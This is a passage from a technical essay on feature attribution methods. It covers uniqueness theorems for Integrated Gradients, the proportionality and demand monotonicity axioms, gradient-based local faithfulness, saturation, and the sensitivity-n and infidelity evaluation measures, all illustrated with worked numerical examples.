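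Their proof translates attribution into cost sharing, a problem from economics for which Friedman and Moulin had already proved a uniqueness theorem. In a cost-sharing problem, the baseline is zero, no input is negative, and the output never falls when a feature rises. Affine scale invariance lets them shift the baseline to zero and flip the sign of negative inputs. To handle outputs that fall, they add a steep enough linear function to the model and then subtract it again. For example, x² − x falls at first as x rises from 0 to 1, but x² and x both only rise. By linearity, the score for x² − x is the score for x² minus the score for x. Friedman and Moulin's theorem should then determine both of those scores.

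Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a gap in this argument. Friedman and Moulin considered only methods whose shares are never negative, which makes sense when extra demand can only raise a cost. An attribution method may give negative scores even when raising a feature can only raise the output, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it. Their counterexample, for a single feature, is the score f(x′) − f(x), which is the IG score with its sign reversed. This method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but for f(x) = x it gives a score of −1 when x rises from 0 to 1.

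The counterexample is aimed at the translation step, but it also undermines the corollary as printed. Reversing the sign of every IG score preserves linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry for any number of features. Completeness would rule out the sign-reversed method, but the corollary doesn't list completeness as a condition.

Completeness still allows some unwanted negative scores. Lundstrom and colleagues give another example while refuting a similar uniqueness claim from the 2017 paper that introduced IG. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and the method collects slopes along a detour from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 as x₁ increases and falls by 1 as x₂ decreases, so the scores are (1, −1). They add up to the true change of 0, but x₂ is 0 in both the baseline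 and the input, and it gets a score of −1 only because the path raised it to 1 and lowered it again.

To exclude such methods, they added non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if the output never falls as the features move towards their input values, in any order or combination. With this condition, the translation into cost sharing works.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published the full theorem in 2025, showing that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. The theorem covers smooth models given by power series and networks that combine such functions with rectified linear units, for all inputs and baselines where IG exists. The list no longer includes the dummy axiom and symmetry because they follow from the other conditions.

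Each condition does a separate job, which is easiest to see by dropping one and looking for another method that satisfies the remaining four:

| Condition dropped | Another method that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Baseline Shapley |
| Completeness | IG with every score doubled |
| Affine scale invariance | IG when the baseline is zero, baseline Shapley otherwise |
| Linearity | IG for functions of a weighted sum, baseline Shapley for all other models |

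The proportionality axiom applies only when the baseline is zero, so it requires little on its own, as the row for affine scale invariance shows. The row for proportionality matters most in practice. Baseline Shapley has every other property on the list, so a user who prefers IG because of this theorem is relying on proportionality alone.

The proof uses non-decreasing positivity to guarantee non-negative shares, so that Friedman and Moulin's theorem applies, and to extend the result from smooth models to networks with kinks. For a network f, the proof takes a sequence of smooth functions whose slopes for feature i approach the slope of f from below. The difference between f and each of these functions never falls as feature i moves towards its input value. By linearity and non-decreasing positivity, feature i's score for f can't be lower than its score for any of the smooth functions, which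 is already known to be the IG score. A second sequence, whose slopes approach from above, gives an upper bound in the same way.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that, for smooth models, IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a condition called symmetric monotonicity, which doesn't involve sums. This condition compares scores per unit, meaning each feature's score divided by the change in that feature. If the slope of model f for feature i is never greater than the slope of model g for feature j anywhere between baseline and input, then the score per unit of i in f must not be greater than that of j in g.

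The condition contains the proportionality axiom, so it isn't independent support for IG. If a function depends only on the sum of its inputs, its slopes in all the inputs are equal at every point. The condition then requires all scores per unit to be equal, which makes the scores proportional to the values. Baseline Shapley satisfies the condition when i and j are the same feature in two models, but not when they are different features. In the threshold fund, it gives Anna ½ per thousand dollars and Ben ¼.

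### From sums to products

The theorem has consequences beyond pooled money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the product x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero. The output is 2¹⁰¹. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both features have switched from 0 to 2. IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, because it divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function, and the 100-to-1 split equitable.

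It isn't obvious how a condition on sums can determine the division of a product. A smaller case, x₁²x₂, shows the mechanism. One can write this product with powers of weighted sums:

x₁²x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³] / 6

At (2, 1), the first cube is 27, and proportionality divides it 2 to 1, into (18, 9). The second cube is 1, with weighted amounts of 2 and −1, so its scores are (2, −1). The last term, 2x₂³, is 2 and doesn't depend on x₁, so its scores are (0, 2). Linearity then gives (18 − 2 − 0, 9 + 1 − 2) / 6, or (8/3, 4/3). These scores add up to the output of 4, and their ratio is 2 to 1, like that of the exponents.

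Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums, so the same procedure works for all polynomials, including x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Anyone who accepts proportional shares for pooled money, along with linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance, must therefore also accept the 100-to-1 split. Someone who accepts the investors' shares but rejects that split should probably doubt linearity, because it extends the judgement about pooled money to x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

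Whether the split is wrong depends on which change to the inputs is considered. Raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01, so x₁ matters far more for small relative changes. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which supports the equal split. The IG shares also don't depend on the features' values, so the division would still be 100 to 1 if x₂ were a thousand times as large as x₁.

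### Money and model inputs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems, at first glance, more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning, and that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. They add that it doesn't suit every cost-sharing problem, since investors may contribute different kinds of things.

The comparison with pooled dollars is fair for a model that uses a weighted sum, even though the inputs have different units, because the weights convert them into a common unit. In the loan model, income and years in the job both become log-odds, and a unit of log-odds has the same effect on the probability whichever feature it came from.

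The zero point is a bigger problem, because an investor who puts in nothing has contributed nothing, but a model input of zero needn't mean that something is absent. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with a black baseline image, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. Affine scale invariance doesn't solve this. It keeps the scores the same when the input and the baseline are rescaled or shifted together, so they don't depend on units. But the scores are proportional to distances from the baseline, and the choice of baseline is still open.

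Sundararajan and Najmi offer a different argument for the axiom in image recognition. Proportionality requires a method to move smoothly from the baseline to the input, as IG does. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are darker versions of the photograph. Baseline Shapley instead runs the model on mixtures of original and black pixels, which are likely to look less realistic. This is a reason to prefer IG when a model behaves erratically on unnatural images, but it is not a reason to give a pixel twice the score because it is twice as bright.

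### Demand monotonicity

Demand monotonicity, a rival condition that also comes from cost sharing, applies when a model's output never falls as feature i rises. It requires that raising feature i while the others stay fixed not lower that feature's score. Sundararajan and Najmi use this condition instead of proportionality to single out baseline Shapley. Their proof relies on the same flawed translation, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that non-decreasing positivity repairs that step.

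IG violates demand monotonicity. Take min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ fixed at 1. IG gives all the credit to the smaller feature, so its scores are (0.9, 0) at x₁ = 0.9 and (0, 1) at x₁ = 1.1. Raising x₁ has raised the output from 0.9 to 1 but cut the score of x₁ from 0.9 to nothing. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally, so the score of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. (For the same function at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives ½ each.)

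The score of x₁ falls even when the sharp corner of the minimum function is smoothed out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that replacing a network's rectified linear units with ever closer smooth approximations makes the IG scores approach those of the original network, as long as the straight path doesn't run along a kink. A close smooth approximation of the minimum therefore has nearly the same scores as the minimum itself at 0.9 and at 1.1, and the score of x₁ falls gradually between those points instead of jumping.

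In economics, such a failure gives people a reason to misstate their demands, because they could pay less by asking for more. In feature attribution, it may lead people who read the scores to the wrong conclusion. For example, a rise in an applicant's income could increase the predicted chance of a loan while the score for income drops to zero.

No method can avoid all such problems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a lemma by Friedman and Moulin that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and they say the same may be true of attribution. A small example proves that no attribution method can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity. Suppose a model returns a household's shortfall, min(x₁ + x₂, 0), where x₁ is savings and x₂ is debt, entered as a negative number. The baseline is zero, and the output never falls when savings rise.

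With savings of 0.5 and a debt of −1, the output is −0.5, and completeness and proportionality together require scores of (0.5, −1). If savings rise to 2, they cover the debt and the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. The scores must then be proportional to 2 and −1 and add up to 0, so both must be 0. The increase in savings therefore lowers their score from 0.5 to 0 under every complete method that satisfies the proportionality axiom, linear or not. Under Baseline Shapley, the score for savings rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which makes more sense, since without the savings the household would be short by 1.

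## Scores proportional to the effect of small changes

IG and baseline Shapley explain the difference between two outputs, so a loan applicant can't learn from their scores what a slightly higher income would do. Potyka and colleagues propose a standard for scores that describe the effect of such small changes. It needs no baseline, and it applies to models with continuous features and a differentiable output, such as logistic regression and many neural networks.

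### The right sign

Their weaker condition, qualitative faithfulness, concerns only the sign of a score. If a feature has a positive score, raising the feature slightly with the others fixed must raise the output, and lowering it slightly must lower the output. For a negative score, the directions are reversed. "Slightly" means within some range around the input, and the range may differ from one input to the next.

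An anomaly detector shows why the condition has to be local. Let x be the deviation of a measurement from its normal value, and suppose the detector converts x² into a probability of an anomaly with the S-shaped logistic function. The probability is 0.56 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1. A negative score at x = −0.5 correctly indicates that increasing x by less than 1 lowers the probability, but increasing it by more than 1 raises the probability.

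The gradient satisfies the local condition for every differentiable model, because a positive slope means the output rises when the feature increases slightly and falls when it decreases slightly. Potyka and colleagues also prove that a qualitatively faithful score never has the opposite sign to the gradient. However, the condition restricts only nonzero scores, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero also satisfies it. A stronger version requires features with a score of zero to have no effect near the input. No method can satisfy that version for the anomaly detector at x = 0, where the output rises in both directions.

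Potyka and colleagues equate qualitative faithfulness with demand monotonicity, but the two conditions differ. Demand monotonicity concerns how a feature's score changes as the feature's value rises. For f(x) = √x, the gradient is always positive, as it should be for an increasing function. But the gradient falls from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.25 at x = 4, and demand monotonicity forbids that decrease.

### The right size

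Quantitative faithfulness requires the sizes of the scores to predict the output change. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores, and change the input by h = (h₁, …, hₙ). The prediction error is

e(h) = f(x + h) − f(x) − (h₁s₁ + … + hₙsₙ)

A method is locally quantitatively faithful if e(h)/‖h‖ approaches zero as h approaches zero, where ‖h‖ is the length of h.

Without the division by ‖h‖, any scores would satisfy the condition, because the actual and predicted changes both shrink to zero with h, and so does the error. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 1, increasing x by h raises the output by 2h + h². A score of 2 leaves an error of h², and a score of 5 leaves an error of h² − 3h. Both errors approach zero as h does, but divided by h they approach 0 and −3, so only the score of 2 satisfies the condition.

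Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is the only locally quantitatively faithful method for a differentiable model. The gradient qualifies because the condition, with the gradient as the scores, is the usual definition of differentiability. To see that nothing else qualifies, suppose the scores s satisfy the condition, and raise only feature i, by h. The error divided by h is

[f(x with xᵢ + h in place of xᵢ) − f(x)] / h − sᵢ

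and it must approach zero. But the fraction approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, so sᵢ must equal that derivative.

The theorem is essentially the textbook fact that a function has at most one derivative at a point, so it adds little to the case for the gradient beyond the definition. Anyone who thinks scores should describe something other than small changes can reject the definition without disputing the proof.

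### Equality and proportionality

The definition by Potyka and colleagues requires each score to equal the output change per unit of its feature, which is stricter than their description of scores as proportional to output changes. A weaker condition would require only that, for some positive number c, c · (h₁s₁ + … + hₙsₙ) predicts the output change with a vanishing relative error. By the same proof, c · sᵢ would then have to equal the partial derivative, so any positive multiple of the gradient would satisfy this condition.

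In logistic regression, the weights are proportional to the effects of small changes in the features on the predicted probability, but not equal to them. If wᵢ is the weight of a feature and p the predicted probability, the gradient of the probability is wᵢ · p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for the applicant with a probability of 0.80 and 0.25 for the reference applicant at 0.50. The weights are enough to compare two features of one applicant, but comparing the effect of income on two applicants requires the gradient, because this factor can differ between them.

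As the temperature example showed, the gradient also depends on the unit in which a feature is measured. Each feature's percentage of the total gradient therefore means little unless the features' units are comparable.

### Scores that approximate the model less well

Potyka and colleagues also claim that the ratio of the gradient's error to that of any other scores approaches zero as the change shrinks. They conclude that every other method is based on an inferior approximation of the model. For x² at x = 1, the gradient leaves an error of h², while a score of 1 leaves an error of h + h². The ratio is h/(1 + h), which approaches zero as h shrinks.

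With several features, the claim holds only for directions in which the gradient and the other scores predict different changes. For example, the gradient of x₁² + x₂² at (1, 1) is (2, 2). If x₁ rises by t and x₂ falls by t, both the gradient and scores of (1, 1) predict no change in the output. The output actually rises by 2t², so the ratio of the two errors is 1 however small t is. The claim also concerns only the limit as changes shrink to zero, so it doesn't determine which scores predict better for a change of a given size.

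### Experiments

Potyka and colleagues tested the gradient on three public datasets: 768 women with or without diabetes, 1,372 genuine or forged banknotes, and 569 breast tumours. They compared it with LIME, SILO, and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by sampling. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the input, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. SILO fits a linear model to training cases that a random forest treats as similar to the input.

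For logistic regression, the weights served as the correct answer. No correct answer was available for the multilayer perceptrons (ordinary neural networks, here with five hidden layers of eight neurons), so the gradient was the reference. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the reference and the scores, averaged over the test cases.

| Data | Model | SILO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
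| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | Logistic regression | 0.975 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | Logistic regression | 0.378 | 0.986 | 0.272 |
| Diabetes | Multilayer perceptron | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.256 |
| Banknotes | Multilayer perceptron | 0.640 | 0.837 | 0.260 |
| Breast tumours | Multilayer perceptron | 0.293 | 0.938 | 0.297 |

The gradient necessarily gets 1.000 in every row, because it is a positive multiple of the weights in logistic regression and is itself the reference for the perceptrons. The experiments therefore measure how closely the other methods agree with the gradient. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is hard to interpret for the perceptrons, and that whether scores should represent the gradient is a philosophical question.

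Rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the scores, and quantitative faithfulness is about those sizes. The paper prints the scores for a few individual cases, which allow a rough check. For the first banknote, the largest weight is 1.36 times the second largest. The ratio of the corresponding scores is 1.36 for the gradient, 1.31 for SILO, 1.27 for LIME and about 32 for SHAP. SILO's scores are all about 1.4 times the gradient and LIME's are roughly half of it, so both methods' scores are close to proportional here but don't meet the stricter requirement of equality.

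The classifier's weights are the wrong standard for judging SHAP, so Potyka and colleagues go too far in concluding that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all. The definitions of completeness and linearity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* imply that, on a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Something similar should hold for logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds. A patient whose body mass index is below average would then get a negative score for it even though its weight is positive. The first diabetes patient fits this pattern, with a slightly negative SHAP score for body mass index, which has the second-largest weight. Over a whole test set, features lie above their averages in some cases and below in others, so even exact SHAP scores should correlate weakly with fixed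 weights. Potyka and colleagues tried other settings for SHAP without improvement, as one would expect if sampling error wasn't the main cause of the mismatch.

LIME could have had the same problem. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) points out that LIME's default software first sorts feature values into ranges, which makes scores depend on whether a value is high or low. The near-perfect correlations therefore suggest that Potyka and colleagues turned this step off.

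SILO's poor result on the tumour data probably has a different cause. The radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus nearly determine one another, so a linear fit to real cases can barely separate their effects. SILO gave one of the radius features a score of −0.583 although that feature's weight was +2.260. Potyka and colleagues describe a more troubling hypothetical case of the same kind, in which a credit model gives low scores to everyone in an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A linear fit may predict the model's output well from income alone, which would make the model look unbiased.

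The gradient avoids this because it measures the effect of changing one feature at a time. It is also much faster, taking at most a third of a millisecond per explanation in these experiments, while LIME took about 9 to 33 milliseconds and SHAP up to three seconds.

### Saturation

The main objection to the gradient is that it can be zero for a feature that affected the output. The one-feature network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the discussion of completeness outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 at x = 2.

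Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. IG satisfies the axiom because it is complete and gives unchanged features a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the axiom essential for any attribution method and report that, in practice, gradients focus on irrelevant features because they violate it.

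Potyka and colleagues reply that the gradient can be zero where a feature's effect switches from positive to negative. They grant that this zero may mislead, because the feature can have an effect nearby. But a smooth model also has small slopes close to such a point, so they think the axiom matters more for discrete features or models that aren't smooth. They add that averaging slopes, as IG does, can also mislead by suggesting a steady effect where the output falls and then rises.

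This reply covers turning points, but saturation is a different case. At x = 2 the network isn't near a turning point, and its output is flat for every x above 1. Smoothness doesn't help either. In the earlier logistic regression whose probability rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, the slope at the end is so small that multiplying the gradient by the changes gives the two features only about 0.01 and 0.02. The sum is 0.03, although the probability rose by more than 0.99. (The ratio is still 1 to 2, as it is for IG, so in this model saturation distorts the sizes of the scores but not the shares.)

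A better defence is that zero correctly measures the effect of small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the network's output at 1. Sensitivity(a) instead concerns the difference between the input and a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness contradicts a local version of sensitivity. In this network, if a feature with no effect near the input must score 0, then x must score 0, but completeness requires it to score 1.

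The defence works only if readers know that the score measures the effect of small changes. Suppose an applicant's income is so high that slightly raising or lowering it would not change the model's output. The gradient for income is then zero, and the applicant could easily conclude that income played no part in the decision.

### Small changes and removal

The two questions can have different answers even without saturation or interactions. Consider

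f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂

at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The output changes by 2, from 0 to 2. The gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 1), so gradient times input also gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3. For IG, the slope for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path and averages 1, so the scores are (1, 1), which add up to 2. Occlusion and baseline Shapley give (1, 1) as well, because the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the other. The whole disagreement comes from the curve in x₁².

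Both inputs are 1 above their baseline values, so one can also read either pair of scores as effects per unit. The table compares the predictions from each pair when only x₁ changes.

| Change in x₁ | Actual output change | Predicted from a score of 2 (gradient) | Predicted from a score of 1 (IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.21 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.19 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 |
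| −1 (removal) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The gradient predicts the change in output better than the IG score does for any increase and for decreases of less than 0.5. The IG score is better for larger decreases and exact for removal.

No single score for x₁ could match every row. If some set of scores predicted every change exactly, then f(x + h) would equal f(x) + h₁s₁ + … + hₙsₙ for every h, so f would be affine. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a more general result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight methods, including the gradient, IG and occlusion, all fit a linear model to the original one, but over different sets of altered inputs. However well an explanation fits on one such set, there is another on which its largest error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. That bound is zero only if the original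 model is linear.

The scores can still agree at particular points of a nonlinear model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that gradient times input adds up to the output for any network of rectified linear units without bias terms. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has gradient (1, 0) at (1, 3), which correctly predicts the effects of small changes and of removing both features. But it predicts that raising x₁ from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the output, when it adds only 2.

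Srinivas and Fleuret object that IG scores can fail to match the effects of small changes in the inputs. Their example has output x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They call the first two results counter-intuitive because a small change in x₁ matters three times as much as the same change in x₂ at all three points. But both results correctly describe how much each input contributed to the output's rise from zero, since x₂ contributed more on the way to (1.5, 1.5) and the two inputs contributed equally on the way to (2, 2).

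Reading complete and linear scores as slopes can cause frequent errors. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, any complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. The gradient is always enough to determine whether sufficiently small changes matter, but how small depends on the model. In experiments that changed features by up to 10% of their range, the gradient could beat IG and SHAP on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

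A user therefore has to choose which changes the scores should predict. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual output changes over a set of alterations that the user specifies. As the alterations shrink to zero, the best scores approach the gradient. If the only alteration is the full step to the baseline, any scores that predict the total change are equally good. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this measure and two removal tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that users need to justify their choice of comparisons by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

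The alternative is to report more than one number per feature. Potyka and colleagues suggest adding second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. For x₁² + x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient and the curvature of x₁ together predict every output change exactly, since changing the features by h₁ and h₂ changes the output by 2h₁ + h₂ + h₁². Srinivas and Fleuret instead give scores to the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. In the saturated network at x = 2, the feature gets 0 and the constant 1 at the start of the formula gets 1. These scores add up to the output and correctly describe small changes, but they don't show that raising x from 0 brought the output to 1.

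## Scores that match the removal of every group of features

The gradient describes small changes, but people also ask what would happen if whole parts of an input were missing. Features can matter a great deal together even when each matters little alone. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a handwritten zero. Unlike occlusion, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. They then removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest score. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals, following IG's ranking had changed it more. They attribute this to the empty centre, where no single pixel matters much but removing several together does.

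To test this idea systematically, they defined sensitivity-n. Since n now stands for the size of a group, let d be the number of features. For a group S, let

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S removed)

A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group S of exactly n features,

Σ aᵢ = Δ(S)

where the sum runs over the features in S.

With n = 1, each score must equal the output change from removing that feature alone, so only occlusion qualifies. With n = d, the only group contains all the features, so the condition is completeness, which IG and baseline Shapley satisfy. For most group sizes in between, there are far more equations than scores. For example, ten features form 252 groups of five, so ten scores would have to satisfy 252 equations.

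### Why interactions make it impossible

Suppose some method satisfies sensitivity-n for every n from 1 to d. The case n = 1 already determines all the scores, because aᵢ must equal Δ({i}). Putting these scores into the equation for any larger group gives

Δ(S) = Σ Δ({i})

So the output change from removing a group must equal the sum of the changes from removing its members separately. The occlusion scores satisfy all the equations if this holds for every group, but no set of scores can satisfy the condition for every n if it fails for even one group.

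The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), is the simplest case in which no scores match every removal. The output is 1, and removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers it to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires scores of (1, 1), but sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1. Occlusion and gradient times input both return (1, 1). IG and baseline Shapley return (½, ½), which matches the change in output when both features are removed but not when only one is.

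Ancona and colleagues say that the methods they compare satisfy every sensitivity-n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The condition itself requires less than linearity. The earlier example x₁² + x₂ isn't linear, but at the input (1, 1), occlusion, IG and baseline Shapley all give scores of (1, 1), which match the change in output from removing any group of features.

Their proof also claims that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal differs from the sum of the separate removals. That isn't true of x₁² + x₂, and interactions can also appear only in larger groups. Consider

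f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)

at (1, 1, 1), again with a baseline of zero. Any one feature is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing one or two features changes nothing, so every pair passes the check, but removing all three lowers the output by 1. The argument from single removals covers this case too, since three scores of 0 can't add up to 1.

### From an equation to a correlation

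Because exact agreement is impossible for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to it. For one input and one value of n, they drew 100 random groups of n features. They summed each group's scores and measured how much the output changed when they set the group's features to zero. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between the sums and the output changes, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They averaged the correlation over about a thousand inputs and repeated the procedure for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the features.

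The test used four datasets. For handwritten digits (MNIST), it used a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each trained with four different activation functions. It also used a small convolutional network for tiny photographs (CIFAR-10), the much larger Inception V3 network for ImageNet photographs, and two networks that classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. "Removing" a pixel meant setting it to zero, which is mid-grey because the pixel values ran from −1 to 1.

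Occlusion was exact for single features, by definition, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues conclude that it is better for finding the few most important features, and that IG, DeepLIFT and LRP are better for measuring the combined effect of many. DeepLIFT was faster than IG and gave very similar scores, except on one of the IMDB networks, an LSTM, which processes the words in sequence and multiplies some of its activations together. The version of DeepLIFT tested isn't complete for such networks. LRP failed with activation functions that don't return zero for an input of zero. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change.

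On the other IMDB network, which was very shallow, all the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. Ancona and colleagues infer that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. Both IMDB networks classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly, so you couldn't tell from their accuracy which one let the words interact.

### What a perfect correlation leaves open

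A correlation ignores the scale of both lists and where they start. Suppose one multiplies every score by a positive number k and then adds the same constant c to each. The sum for a group of n features changes from Σ aᵢ to

k · Σ aᵢ + n · c

If all groups have the same size, n · c is the same for each, so the new sums are a linear function of the old ones and the correlation stays the same. Multiplying the scores by k doesn't change each feature's share of the total, but adding c does.

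For f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the correct scores are (3, 2, 1), or shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. Adding 100 to each score gives (103, 102, 101). Removing one feature at a time changes the output by 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation between these changes and the new scores is 1. Removing pairs changes the output by 5, 4 and 3, the scores for each pair sum to 205, 204 and 203, and the correlation is again 1. But the shares are now 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%, as if the three features mattered almost equally. Subtracting 2 from the correct scores gives (1, 0, −1), which also produces correlations of 1 for single features and pairs, even though these scores add up to zero and so have no defined shares.

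The correlation is undefined when n = d because there is only one group, so the test can't check completeness. It can also be undefined when n = 1. On the product x₁x₂, for example, removing either feature changes the output by the same amount, and a correlation can't be computed when the output changes don't vary.

When the groups differ in size, adding a constant to every score lowers the correlation, but only slightly. In the three-feature example, the scores (103, 102, 101) still have a correlation of 0.88 with the changes in output across all seven non-empty groups.

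Researchers continue to use the fixed-size version. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variance-based alternative to SHAP, reports a "faithfulness correlation" from 100 draws of six features each. Adding 10 to every score would raise every sum by 60 and leave the correlation unchanged. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also defines fidelity as the correlation between summed scores and the output changes when sets of features are set to their baseline values. These correlations can show that a method tends to give higher total scores to groups that affect the output more, but they can't support a claim that one feature accounts for twice as much of the output as another.

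Large images also cause a sampling problem. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so 100 random groups are a tiny sample. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) therefore cut each image into segments and removed random groups of segments, which they call Seg-Sensitivity-n. They computed the original and segmented measures 100 times each on 256 images per dataset. On the three datasets with large photographs, repeated runs of the segmented measure agreed with one another much better than runs of the original did. The improvement was smaller on small images.

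The segmented version follows the original equation less closely, however, because a segment's score is the average of its pixels' scores, not their sum. Suppose each pixel contributes 0.01 to a linear model's output. Removing a segment of 100 pixels then changes the output by 1, and removing one of 10 pixels changes it by 0.1, but both segments have a score of 0.01. So even exact pixel scores can produce segment scores that don't correlate perfectly with the changes in output. The effect is slight when the segments are about the same size.

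### Squared error instead of correlation

To make the sizes of the scores count, one can measure the gap between predicted and actual changes directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, do this with infidelity, the squared-error measure that came up in the discussion of small changes. They had two complaints about the correlation: it is hard to optimize, and it covers only removals to a single baseline. Their definition is

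infidelity = E[ (I₁φ₁ + … + I_dφ_d − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random alteration subtracted from the input, φ contains a score per unit of each feature, and E is the average over the alterations the user has chosen. If the alterations remove groups of features, Iᵢ is xᵢ − x′ᵢ for each removed feature and 0 for the others. If we define each feature's score as aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)φᵢ, the prediction is the sum of the removed features' scores. Infidelity is then the average squared difference between the two sides of the sensitivity-n equation, over groups of any size.

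The scores with the lowest infidelity come from an ordinary linear regression without an intercept, in which the alterations predict the output changes:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

This formula requires the matrix E[I Iᵀ] to be invertible, which means the alterations must vary enough to separate the features.

For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), give equal weight to removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both. The actual change is 1 each time, so

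infidelity = ⅓ · [ (a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)² + (a₁ + a₂ − 1)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. The solution is (⅔, ⅔).

| Scores | Predicted change without x₁ | Without x₂ | Without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| (½, ½), from IG and baseline Shapley | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1/6 |
| (⅔, ⅔), from least squares | ⅔ | ⅔ | 4/3 | 1/9 |

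The scores with the lowest infidelity violate completeness, since they add up to 4/3 and the output changes by only 1. They also miss the change from each of the three removals by ⅓. Among complete scores, (½, ½) has the lowest infidelity, so requiring completeness in this example raises the lowest possible infidelity from 1/9 to 1/6.

These numbers depend on the weights. If the joint removal counts q times as much as each single one, the best score for each feature is (1 + q)/(1 + 2q). It equals 1 when q is 0, which is the occlusion score, and approaches ½, the baseline Shapley score, as q grows. Yeh and colleagues prove the general version. Occlusion minimizes infidelity when the alterations remove single features. Shapley values minimize it when a group of k features has a weight proportional to

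(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

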